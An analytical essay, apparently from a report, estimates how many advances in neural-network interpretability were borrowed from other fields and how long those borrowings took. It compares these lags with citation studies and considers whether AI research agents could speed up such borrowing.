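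Engineers can still build copying into a model. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a purpose-built copying head. On a test with 128-token sequences, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, and they copied better. Training evidently produces fewer induction heads when a designed part does the copying.

### From transformers to human memory

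In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Li, Benna and colleagues carried the idea in the other direction. Psychologists study episodic memory by asking people to learn a list of words and recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall its neighbors on the list next, more often those after it than those before.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model explains this pattern with a slowly changing context vector, an idea that Marc Howard and Michael Kahana published in 2002. With each word, the context changes by

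tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βuᵢ

where uᵢ is the context that word i brings to mind, β controls how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector's length at 1. Recalling a word brings back the context in which the person learned it, and that context in turn brings back neighboring words. Li and colleagues showed that these two steps correspond to an induction head that uses Q-composition. The word retrieves something like its earlier position, which then picks out what came next. With β at 1, and with each recalled word bringing back only the context it had before the experiment, the model recalls the list in exact order, as an ideal induction head would. At lower values of β it sometimes skips words, as people do.

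The memory model was fitted to attention heads in 12 language models. For the top induction heads, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β fell in a range similar to that for human recall.

The fit does not show that transformers remember as people do. The memory model also fitted some heads that are not induction heads well, and it updates its context one word at a time, unlike attention. Removing the heads that fitted best reduced in-context learning in most of the models tested, but Li and colleagues acknowledged that some other property of those heads could be responsible. They suggested that the K-composition circuit might serve as an alternative model of human memory. If memory researchers adopt it, psychologists will have borrowed a mechanism that interpretability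 researchers found in transformers.

The comparison is only grade-five evidence about the origin of induction heads, since different researchers made it three years later.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

F − E is four years, from 2017 to 2021. The uptake lag is one year when counted in whole years, from 2021 to 2022. However, outside researchers had replicated the main findings by March 2022, less than three months after the first paper.

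Researchers could have found much of the circuit earlier. Language researchers had described previous-token heads by 2019, and work on the neural cache had shown in 2016 that copying what followed a similar context improves predictions. The need for two layers follows from the definition of attention, so someone could have worked it out on paper in 2017. But earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who otherwise criticized the newer community's claims to originality, credited the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact.

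Other parts would have been much harder to predict, because nothing in the research on copying or compression implied them. By training models and watching them, researchers learned that the circuit forms abruptly, that its formation is visible in the loss curve, and that the gain from context is then nearly the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

The discovery depended on simplifying the model. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs, which make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they could not yet interpret them. They acknowledged that the remaining mathematics was mostly familiar. The experiments did not need large models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, reported that models easily learn induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

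## The count and the lags

Eleven of the sixteen advances in the table are imports under the strict rule, which requires the first paper to name its source. The lenient rule, which accepts weaker evidence, adds two more. S, E, F and U are the source, enabling, first-use and uptake dates, and the rows are in order of first use.

| Advance | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Grade | S | E | F | U | Source lag | Opportunity lag | Uptake lag |
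|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization | Reinvention | Import | 3 | 1959 | 2006 | 2009 | 2015 | 50 | 3 | 6 |
| Representational similarity analysis | Import | Import | 1 | 2008 | 2012 | 2014 | – | 6 | 2 | – |
| Linear probes | Reinvention | Import | 2 | 2001 | 2012 | 2016 | 2019 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | Import | Import | 1 | 1974 | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | 42 | 4 | 4 |
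| Canonical correlation (SVCCA) | Import | Import | 1 | 1936 | 2012 | 2017 | – | 81 | 5 | – |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Import | Import | 1 | 1953 | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 64 | 5 | 3 |
| Influence functions | Import | Import | 1 | 1974 | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 43 | 5 | 3 |
| Activation patching | Import | Import | 1 | 2001 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Logit lens | Native | Native | – | – | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | – | 3 | 2 |
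| Causal abstraction | Import | Import | 1 | 2017 | 2017 | 2021 | – | 4 | 4 | – |
| Sparse dictionaries | Import | Import | 1 | 1996 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Induction heads | Native | Native | – | – | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | – | 4 | 1 |
| Toy models of superposition | Mixed | Mixed | 3 | 2006 | 2012 | 2022 | 2022 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Singular learning theory | Import | Import | 1 | 2001 | 2012 | 2023 | – | 22 | 11 | – |
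| Computational mechanics | Import | Import | 1 | 1989 | 2017 | 2024 | – | 35 | 7 | – |
| Global workspace theory | Import | Import | 1 | 1988 | 2017 | 2026 | – | 38 | 9 | – |

A dash marks a missing date or a lag that does not apply. For the two native inventions, the opportunity lag is F − E. The uptake years for integrated gradients and influence functions are upper limits.

The date for linear probes is open to dispute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, credits the first probes to two language papers from 2015, a year earlier than the table does. Mueller and colleagues point out that those papers probed static word vectors, which do not count here as the inside of a network.

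### Most of the source lag came before the networks existed

The source lags of the eleven strict imports run from 4 to 81 years, with a median of 35. Their opportunity lags run from 2 to 11 years, with a median of 5. Under the lenient rule, the median source lag is still 35 years and the median opportunity lag is 4.

The eleven source lags add up to 379 years, and the opportunity lags to only 59. For about 84 percent of the 379 years, nobody could have made the import because the networks did not exist. Canonical correlation is the extreme case, with 76 of its 81 years before 2012.

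Once the networks existed, older ideas did not take much longer to borrow than newer ones. The median opportunity lag is 5 years for the five imports with the longest source lags and 4 years for the five with the shortest.

The opportunity lag is therefore the better starting point for forecasting how soon researchers will apply an existing idea to an existing kind of network. A forecaster who started from the source lag would predict a wait of decades, because that lag includes years when there was nothing to apply the idea to. If a new kind of network replaces the transformer, the opportunity lag starts again for every method that has to be rebuilt for it. The source lag is still useful for deciding where to look for ideas. More than half of the borrowed ideas were at least 35 years old when they reached interpretability, so someone who searched only the recent literature of other fields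 would have missed most of them.

The median lag of 5 years depends little on the enabling dates. Transformers date from 2017, but Mueller and colleagues describe BERT and GPT-2 as the first successful large pretrained language models built on them. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and counting from that year shortens five of the lags by two years each but leaves the median at 5. If we instead use later enabling dates for global workspace theory and singular learning theory, which suit them better, their lags fall to 4 and 7 years and the median falls to 4.

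The uptake lags are weaker evidence because only five of the eleven imports have an uptake date. The median lag for those five is at most 3 years, but it leaves out methods that were slow to catch on. Some of the other six are too recent to have become common, and causal abstraction has users but never became standard.

### How far the share can move

Eleven of sixteen is 69 percent. With so few cases, the Wilson interval is a better measure of the uncertainty than the textbook formula, which can give limits above 100 percent when the share is high. For a share p in a sample of n, the interval is

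[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For eleven of sixteen it runs from 44 to 86 percent, so the sample is compatible with a field that borrows slightly less than half of its advances and with one that borrows nearly all of them.

Reclassifying a few cases moves the share about as much.

| Rule | Imports | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
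| Strict | 11 of 16 | 69% | 44–86% |
| Lenient | 13 of 16 | 81% | 57–93% |
| Lenient, with superposition as an import | 14 of 16 | 88% | 64–97% |
| Strict, with patching and causal abstraction as one advance | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42–85% |
| Strict, with singular learning theory as network research | 10 of 16 | 63% | 39–82% |
| Strict, with statistics as part of machine learning | 8 of 16 | 50% | 28–72% |
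| Strict, with the rest of machine learning as another discipline | 13 of 18 | 72% | 49–88% |

The count depends most on where the field's boundary lies. Many machine learning researchers regard statistics as part of their own subject, and on that view canonical correlation, influence functions and singular learning theory are not borrowings. Limiting the field to interpretability adds two borrowings that the strict count leaves out, the top-k rule for sparse autoencoders and centered kernel alignment, because both came from elsewhere in machine learning.

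Citation habits may make the strict count too low, an error that the table cannot show. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability affects natural language processing, cites research showing that most citations are to papers less than five years old and that the field has become more insular. If interpretability researchers cite in the same way, some of them used old ideas without naming the source.

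The interval also assumes independent random draws, but causal abstraction and activation patching share an operation, and nobody drew the cases at random.

### Methods from a list that someone else chose

All sixteen advances are well known, several of them partly because they came from an unexpected field. Tracing famous methods back to their source fields readily turns up borrowed methods but tends to miss those invented within interpretability. A fairer test is to classify everything on a list that other people compiled for another purpose.

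The 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues suits this count because it has to explain the methods those problems concern. The table covers the methods it explains for breaking a trained network into parts, describing the parts, finding concepts and circuits, and steering the model. The table adds parameter decomposition, which three of the review's contributors helped to introduce in the same month as the review.

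| Method | First use | Class | Outside source, or method it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 1991 | Import | Statistics, 1901 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 2018 | Import | Analysis of images and text, 1999 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2021 | Import | Sparse coding, 1996 |
| Transcoders | 2024 | Native | Sparse autoencoders |
| Crosscoders | 2024 | Native | Sparse autoencoders |
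| Parameter decomposition | 2025 | Mixed | Minimum description length, 1978 |
| Highly activating examples | 2009 or earlier | Reinvention | Preferred stimuli, 1959 |
| Feature synthesis | 2009 | Reinvention (lenient: import) | Preferred stimuli, 1959 |
| Integrated gradients | 2016 | Import | Game theory, 1974 |
| Logit lens | 2020 | Native | – |
| Tuned lens | 2023 | Native | Logit lens |
| Activation patching | 2020 | Import | Causal inference, 2001 |
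| Path patching | 2022 | Import | Causal inference, 2001; activation patching |
| Causal scrubbing | 2022 | Native | Activation patching |
| Attribution patching | 2023 | Native | Activation patching |
| Distributed alignment search | 2023 | Native | Activation patching |
| Automated circuit discovery | 2023 | Native | Activation patching |
| Patchscopes | 2024 | Native | Activation patching |
| Linear probes | 2016 | Reinvention (lenient: import) | Decoding of brain scans, 2001 |
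| Contrast-consistent search | 2022 | Native | Linear probes |
| Steering vectors | 2023 | Native | – |
| Automated feature descriptions | 2022 | Native | – |

Three of these classifications need a defense. A steering vector is a fixed vector v that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, h ← h + αv, to push its behavior toward some concept. They often compute v by subtracting the average activations on prompts without the concept from the average on prompts with it. Sharkey and colleagues report that the method was directly inspired by the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. That hypothesis grew out of research on networks and word vectors, so the method is native. A neuroscientist might object that in 1990 researchers biased monkeys' judgments toward one direction of motion by stimulating cells tuned to it. Readers who find this match specific enough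 could call steering a reinvention.

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input using few features at a time, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, not only its activations. Transcoders also have a precedent in image processing, where by 2010 engineers were sharpening images by finding a sparse code for a blurred patch and applying the same code to a dictionary of sharp patches. The resemblance is only grade-six evidence, but it could be enough to reclassify transcoders as a reinvention.

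Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, their algorithm estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only the top contributors active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced that step with a learned estimate of each component's causal importance and described the result as a bridge to causal mediation analysis. Finding the shortest description is an old aim in information theory, but splitting a trained network's weights this way seems to be new, so the method is a mixed case under either rule.

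Six of the 22 methods are strict imports (27 percent, with an interval from 13 to 48 percent). Under the lenient rule, eight are imports (36 percent). The strict share is less than half the 69 percent among the famous cases.

Part of the difference comes from counting refinements separately. Ten of the 22 methods build on another method in the table. Of the other twelve, five are imports under the strict definition (42 percent, with an interval from 19 to 68 percent) and seven under the lenient one (58 percent). A simple count also understates what borrowing contributed, because seven of the twelve native methods build directly on sparse autoencoders or activation patching. A forecaster who cares about the number of new methods should count them as native, but most of them would not exist in their present form without those two imports.

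The review's selection is biased. The review lists methods, so it leaves out discoveries about networks, such as induction heads, which are more likely to be native. It also leaves out some imports. It mentions Shapley values and influence functions mainly as part of an earlier kind of interpretability, and adding both would raise the strict share to 33 percent. It places singular learning theory among theories that had not yet given interpretability researchers objects they could easily use, or that nobody had successfully linked to the subject, although Chen and others had applied it to the toy model in 2023.

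The library that *Mechanist* gives its research agents provides a rough check. It sorts 32 methods into eleven families, and three of the families (also 27 percent) rest on strict imports: dictionary learning, causal attribution and Shapley values. The agreement is weak evidence, because the library and the review contain many of the same methods. A better test would weight each method by how often researchers use it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) labels each paper it surveys with its main method for locating a mechanism and its main method for changing behavior, so someone could do this for recent work.

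The lags vary less than the share does. The median opportunity lag for the six imports in the review's list is 4 years, counting principal component analysis from the small recurrent networks of 1990.

### The imports that are missing

Both lists contain only imports already made, which biases the lags downward. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A person whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only if they died within 16 days, and one whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within 5. The sample's average time from symptoms to death is therefore shorter than the true average.

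Similarly, as of December 2026, an idea that researchers could have applied to transformers from 2017 can appear in the table only if it waited nine years or less. Global workspace theory waited exactly nine. The effect is visible in the table, which at the end of 2021 would have held eight strict imports with a median opportunity lag of 4 years and a maximum of 5. The three imports since then waited 7, 9 and 11 years.

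The bias can be large. Suppose nine ideas from other fields became usable in 2017, and researchers will eventually import them after 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30 years. The true median is 8 years, but someone who counts in 2026 finds only the first five imports and reports a median of 4 years.

The remedy is to include the four ideas that are still waiting. Their waits are right-censored, which means that we know only that each is longer than nine years. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard survival curve, can use that partial information. It estimates the proportion of ideas still waiting after t years as

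S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all import times tᵢ up to t

where nᵢ is the number of ideas still waiting just before time tᵢ and dᵢ is the number imported at that time. In the example, the curve steps down through 8/9, 7/9, 6/9 and 5/9, and reaches 4/9 at 8 years. It first falls below one half there, so the estimated median is 8, which is correct.

We can apply the same calculation to the eleven real imports by adding ideas that have gone unborrowed since 2017. Adding six raises the estimated median lag from 5 to 7 years. With ten, more than half of all the ideas would still be unborrowed after nine years. Candidates include the rules of transportability from causal inference and the encoding models that neuroscientists use routinely. Nobody knows how many others there are, and the estimated median depends largely on that number.

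A real survival curve would therefore need a list of candidate ideas fixed before anyone knew which would succeed. Each idea would need a starting date, which should be the year its import became possible, and either an import date or the date of the latest check. Ideas that join the list late need separate treatment, which *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes for patients. If someone compiles a list in 2024 of ideas not yet applied to transformers, every idea on it has already gone seven years without being imported. Each should enter the calculation at year seven, because ideas imported sooner could not have been on the list.

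The curve would also have to record failures. Suppose researchers had tried two more ideas in the example and given up on both for good. Six of eleven ideas would then remain unimported after nine years, and the curve would not reach a median. Most failures go unpublished, but a few appear as baselines in papers about something else. One is independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. Barez and colleagues recount that early studies tried it on network activations and found no improvement over sparse autoencoders. In 2026 Liu and Han got comparable results from it and attributed the earlier failure to implementations poorly suited to the scale and statistics of the data. An idea listed as a failed import in 2024 might therefore be listed as a slow success in 2026.

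### Why a lag is not a rate

The median opportunity lag measures how long a typical idea took to be imported. The number of imports per year also depends on how many usable ideas are available. If one field has ten such ideas and another has a hundred, and each imports half of them within five years, the median lag is the same but the second field imports ten times as many.

The eleven strict imports fall between 2014 and 2026, a rate of about 0.85 a year. If imports arrive at random at a constant rate, the count is consistent with any rate from about 0.4 to 1.5 a year. Five fall between 2014 and 2019 and six between 2020 and 2026, so the frequency barely changed.

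The amount of research grew over this time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. The number of imports may depend little on how many people work in the field, perhaps because a few researchers with the right background make most of them. It is at least as likely that the count misses recent imports, since a method takes some years to become famous enough to be listed. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

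At a rate of 0.85 a year, a forecaster would expect three or four more borrowings of this prominence from 2027 to the end of 2030, or between two and six given the uncertainty in the rate alone. Smaller borrowings that never become famous would be in addition to these.

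## What delayed the imports, and how long ideas take to cross fields elsewhere

For the eleven strict imports, the delays after suitable networks existed total 59 years. Researchers may have lacked public models, computing power, a problem that called for the idea, a shared vocabulary, or a colleague who knew both fields. Each import could happen only after the last of its obstacles was removed, so removing any of the others sooner would not have made it happen earlier.

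### What the imports were waiting for

Canonical correlation is the clearest example of a import delayed by the lack of a network to study, since almost all of the delay came before deep image networks existed. But some researchers used small networks instead. Laakso and Cottrell compared representations in 2000, and Keinan and colleagues applied the Shapley value in 2004.

Public weights mattered most for activation patching. Vig and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in April 2020, five months after OpenAI released the largest version. For the five imports first used on transformers, the delays counted from 2017 add up to 27 years. GPT-2's absence would explain 10 of those years if all five had needed it. Computational mechanics did not, since Shai and colleagues trained their own small transformer on artificial data, which others could have done in 2017.

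Influence functions are the clearest case of an import delayed by too little computing power, because the exact calculation is far too large for a deep network. But one of the shortcuts that Koh and Liang used in 2017 was only a year old, so a method that needed less computation helped as much as faster machines did. A lack of computing power can't explain the delay for the toy model of superposition, because an ordinary computer in 2012 could have trained a network with five features and two dimensions.

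Few researchers used sparse dictionaries on transformers until *Toy Models of Superposition* described a problem they might solve. In this case, the need for an idea affected how widely researchers used it more than when they first used it. Representational similarity analysis is a counterexample, because it reached deep networks in only two years even though Kriegeskorte was trying to explain the brain and interpretability researchers had not asked for it.

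The best example of a vocabulary barrier is "mixed selectivity", the neuroscientists' name for polysemantic responses. A search for either term would probably have missed the papers that used the other. Pearl's vocabulary was also different, since he wrote about drugs, aspirin and mediators, but Vig and colleagues translated all of it into network terms within three years of the first transformers. A formula may be easier to translate than an observation, because each symbol needs a counterpart.

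Computational mechanics is also the best example of a borrowing that needed someone who knew both fields, since Riechers had worked on the theory before bringing it to transformers. Activation patching is again the counterexample, because Vig and colleagues worked from Pearl's paper.

Each of these explanations rests on a single history that nobody can rerun. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2020) lists other causes of late recognition that sociologists of science have proposed, including information overload, poor promotion, an author's low standing and conflict with accepted theory. The interpretability cases show little sign of resistance from established researchers, though published papers would seldom record it.

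### What language researchers cite

Citations give a rough idea of how much researchers read outside their own field. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined about 77,000 natural language processing papers and their 3.1 million citations. Computer science received 81.8 percent of the citations, linguistics 7.6 percent, mathematics 2.8 percent and psychology 2.6 percent. In 1990, computer science's share had been about 54 percent.

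They summarized the spread of citations in an index:

diversity = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of citations that goes to each field. If 80 percent go to one field and 20 percent to another, the index is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, while an even split gives 0.5. Between 1980 and 2020 the index fell by 0.18 for language processing, while the average for 23 fields rose by 0.08. Language-processing papers also cite one another far more than they did, with the share rising from 5 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 2020. But by 2022 that share had only reached the average for all fields. The field is more unusual in how few of its remaining citations go beyond computer science.

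Language researchers also cite recent work. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) found that the works they cite are 9.44 years old on average, the lowest average among 22 fields, though medicine's was almost the same. Mathematics averaged 11.52 years. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 preprints and found that the average age of references in AI papers fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. Nguyen and Eger attributed the fall to the pace of AI research, not to neglect of older work.

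The average age of cited works can fall even if researchers read as much old work as before. Suppose a paper cites ten works that are 20 years old and ten that are 2 years old, for an average of 11. If it also cites another 20 that are 2 years old because there is more to cite, the average drops to 6.5, with all the old works still cited. When Wahle and colleagues tried to correct for the growing number of papers, the decline they measured for language processing shrank only from 12.8 to 10.4 percent. The dispute therefore remains open.

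These habits make a researcher less likely to come across a 35-year-old theorem from another discipline. But importing an idea takes only one researcher reading one outside paper, so a field that rarely cites other fields can still have borrowed many of its best-known advances from them.

### How fast citations cross fields

Across science, papers tend to take longer to cite work from other disciplines than work from their own. Rinia and colleagues (2001), in *Citation delay in interdisciplinary knowledge exchange*, found this tendency in three sets of references, the largest containing more than 11 million references from 1998 publications.

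Citations from other fields can arrive only slightly later than citations from a paper's own field. Abramo and D'Angelo (2024), in *Analyzing the inter-domain vs intra-domain knowledge flows*, followed about 2 million papers from 2015. On average, 41.6 percent of a paper's citations came from its own subject category after two years and 38.3 percent after seven, so the share from other categories rose slightly. The two averages cover somewhat different papers, because 19 percent of the papers had no citations after two years.

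Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*, asked a different question, which was how soon other researchers cite a paper that itself draws on several fields. They scored 16.5 million journal articles from 1970 to 2007 by

RS = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of a paper's references in field i, and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between fields i and j, which is large if their papers cite different literatures. A paper with half its references in each of two fields at a distance of 0.8 scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. A paper that cites only one field scores 0.

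They then found the year in which each paper's citations peaked, leaving out the 30 percent of papers that had no citations or no clear peak. Citations peaked an average of 8.6 years after publication for the most interdisciplinary 5 percent of papers and 7.1 years for the least interdisciplinary 5 percent. The difference was 29 percent in biology and under 3 percent in medicine.

With so many papers, chance can't explain the effect, but it is too small to help much in predicting when any one paper will peak. Interdisciplinarity alone accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variation in peak times. Two papers that Zhang and colleagues used as illustrations scored 0.18 and 0.59 for interdisciplinarity. After they controlled for team size, authors' records, journal, institution, field and year, a difference of that size corresponded to a delay of about 0.4 years.

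An earlier version of the study, *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), suggested that papers with unconventional combinations of references may be too far from any established community to find readers quickly. The delay appeared only for these papers, which supports that explanation.

One exception is a set of papers from a US program on human and social dynamics, which Garner, Porter and Newman (2014) studied in *Distance and velocity measures*. The fields citing these papers were more distant than those citing a matched group of heavily cited papers, but the delays were similar.

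Barriers between fields may also be falling. In *Shorter Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References*, Varga (2019) linked papers from the same year if they cited the same work, then counted the steps between randomly chosen pairs. The average fell from 5.33 in 1950 to 3.18 in 2018, partly because fields cited one another more.

### Papers recognized decades later

Bibliometricians call a paper a Sleeping Beauty if it attracts little notice for years and then many citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22 million papers on this quality by drawing a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year:

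B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed over the years up to the peak

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 follows the line and scores 0. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. The scores showed no gap between ordinary papers and late bloomers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree.

Researchers in other fields seem to discover many of these papers. For about 80 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own subject category. For example, a 1977 paper describing one social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test. Like the work on sparse dictionaries, it became useful once someone had a problem it fitted.

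A method can be in use long before its original paper is widely cited. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis has one of the highest scores because its citations rose sharply only in 2002. But Elman had applied the technique to a neural network in 1991, and statisticians had used it for decades before that without citing Pearson much.

Zhao and colleagues looked for delayed combinations of ideas. From 940 million pairs of papers that had appeared together in a reference list, they selected about 52,000 pairs that later papers often cited together. In 1,196 of these, or about 2 percent, joint citations took at least ten years to become common, with a median wait of 14 years. Only 128 of the 1,267 papers in those pairs were themselves Sleeping Beauties by the study's criteria. So researchers had usually been slow to connect the two papers, even though neither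 had been overlooked for long.

In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed the evidence in 2011 and found that estimates clustered around that figure, but the underlying studies had measured the delay between different points. Citations don't reliably show when a finding was first used, because companies can use it before scientists notice it. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) therefore examines whether late-recognized medical papers appear in patents, and whether this happens before other scientists take them up.

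### Which delays are comparable

| Measure | Start | End | Nearest measure in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation peak | A paper drawing on several fields appears | Its citations peak | Uptake lag |
| Age of references to other fields | The cited work appears | A paper in another field cites it | Source lag |
| Sleeping Beauty | The original paper appears | Its citations surge | Source lag plus uptake lag |
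| Delayed pair | The later of two papers appears | Papers begin to cite both together often | Opportunity lag plus uptake lag |
| Research to medical practice | Varies between studies | Doctors use the result | Source lag plus uptake lag |

None of these figures is an opportunity lag, so they can't be used to check the median of 5 years. The delayed pairs are the closest comparison, because their wait also starts only once both ingredients exist. But Zhao and colleagues excluded waits of less than ten years, and ten of the eleven interpretability imports had opportunity lags shorter than that. The medical figure includes time for patient trials and regulatory approval, which an experiment on a network doesn't need.

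The citation studies suggest that crossing fields adds a modest delay, about a year and a half even between the extreme groups that Zhang and colleagues compared. Among the advances first used on transformers, the five imports had a median opportunity lag of 4 years, and the two native inventions took 3 and 4 years. Crossing fields therefore seems to have added little time for a typical import, but two native inventions are a very small comparison group, and imports that have not happened yet would raise the imports' median.

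### How much new work combines old ideas

Many economists think that most inventions combine existing ideas. In 1998 Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this assumption. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950, so the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what anyone can test. In Weitzman's model, growth eventually depends on the resources for developing ideas rather than on the supply of ideas. If interpretability works the same way, the number of imports depends on how many candidates researchers can try.

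*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) tested the combinatorial view on US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes from a list of about 161,000 technologies. Some 77 percent of the patents had at least two codes, and about 60 percent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. New codes became rare after about 1870.

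Most inventions are therefore combinations, but many combine closely related things. The codes belong to 474 broad classes, and in about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes came from one class. Since about 12 percent of recent patents had only one code, roughly 44 percent combined codes from different classes. That figure is not comparable with the share of imports in interpretability, because two classes of technology can be much closer to each other than neuroscience is to machine learning.

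Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured how unusual the combinations of journals cited in 17.9 million papers were. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for instance, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* more often than expected by chance, and with *Life Sciences* less often.

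Most papers relied on familiar pairs. In the 1990s, fewer than 3 percent of papers had a typical pair that was rarer than chance would predict, and about 41 percent had such pairs among the most unusual tenth of their pairs. The researchers then counted hits, the 5 percent of papers with the most citations after eight years.

| References | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Mostly very conventional, with some unusual pairs | 9.11 |
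| Mostly very conventional, without unusual pairs | 5.82 |
| Less conventional, with some unusual pairs | 5.33 |
| Less conventional, without unusual pairs | 2.05 |

Activation patching plausibly fits the first row, since Vig and colleagues added a definition from causal inference to a familiar kind of language model study. The figures are correlations, and better researchers may be more likely to write such papers.

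They also suggest part of the reason why imports make up 69 percent of the famous advances in interpretability but only 27 percent of the methods in the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Among mostly conventional papers, those with some unusual pairs were about 1.6 times as likely to become hits. If 27 percent of all methods were imports, and imports had the same advantage in becoming famous, they would make up about 37 percent of the famous ones, which would explain only about a quarter of the gap.

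## What the count implies for AI systems that do interpretability research

If interpretability researchers took most of their main advances from published work in other fields, an AI system that has read that work might make the remaining borrowings quickly. The argument goes like this:

1. Most of the field's major advances were imports.
2. Their sources were already in print, often for decades.
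3. A language model trained on the literature of every field knows those sources and many others.
4. Automated researchers could therefore make the remaining imports much faster than people would.

The count supports the first premise for famous advances, 69 percent of which are strict imports, but not for the methods in the review by Sharkey and colleagues, of which 27 percent are. The second premise is true of imports by definition, and the third is plausible. The conclusion also requires that ignorance of the sources caused much of the delay, and that many usable ideas have yet to be borrowed.

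### Objections and replies

Someone can know an idea without seeing where it applies. Bricken and colleagues cited the top-k rule in 2023, but another group used it a year later to improve sparse autoencoders. Defenders of the argument can reply that an AI system could find such applications without insight, by taking methods one at a time, looking for a counterpart to each term inside a network, and running the result. Vig and colleagues' use of Pearl's formula shows that such a translation can be exact.

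Most candidate imports will fail, however, so someone has to identify the ones that work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates would work, and a quick experiment passes 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. It passes 8 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so only 7 percent of the ideas that pass would work. If the experiment passed just 1 percent of the bad ideas, the figure would be 45 percent. Quick experiments therefore overcome the objection only if they also reject nearly all the bad ideas.

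Researchers found the logit lens and induction heads by experimenting on networks, and reading would not have produced either. AI agents can run experiments too, and neither discovery needed much computing power, so it is reasonable to expect agents to make similar ones. But those discoveries wouldn't come from an agent's knowledge of other fields, so they wouldn't support the original argument, which relies on that knowledge.

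Researchers may also have borrowed the easiest ideas first. The most recent borrowings took a long time, which fits this explanation, although slow borrowings would appear late in any count. But the supply of ideas to borrow grows whenever another field publishes something new or engineers build a new kind of network. Nobody has a list of the ideas that remain, so this disagreement is hard to settle.

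### Searching the literature for missed connections

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help them, and in 1989 a small clinical trial found that it helped some patients.

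Swanson's approach became known as literature-based discovery. It looks for an A and a C that nobody has linked, where one literature links A to B and another links B to C. The number of candidates makes this difficult, because if A has 100 known links and each of those has 100 more, there are up to 10,000 chains to consider. Simple programs of this kind also work only if B has the same name in both literatures, so they would have missed the match between mixed selectivity and polysemantic neurons. Language models can match ideas by meaning, which should remove much of the naming barrier.

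*Mechanist* describes the closest modern equivalent in interpretability. The system's agents draw hypotheses from a graph of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields, so they can use findings from subjects such as neuroscience. Evaluators rated its hypotheses more novel, important and testable than those of two other AI systems. When the researchers removed the graph, the hypotheses drew on a narrower range of knowledge. But the graph covers research on AI, so this test doesn't measure what the papers from other fields contributed.

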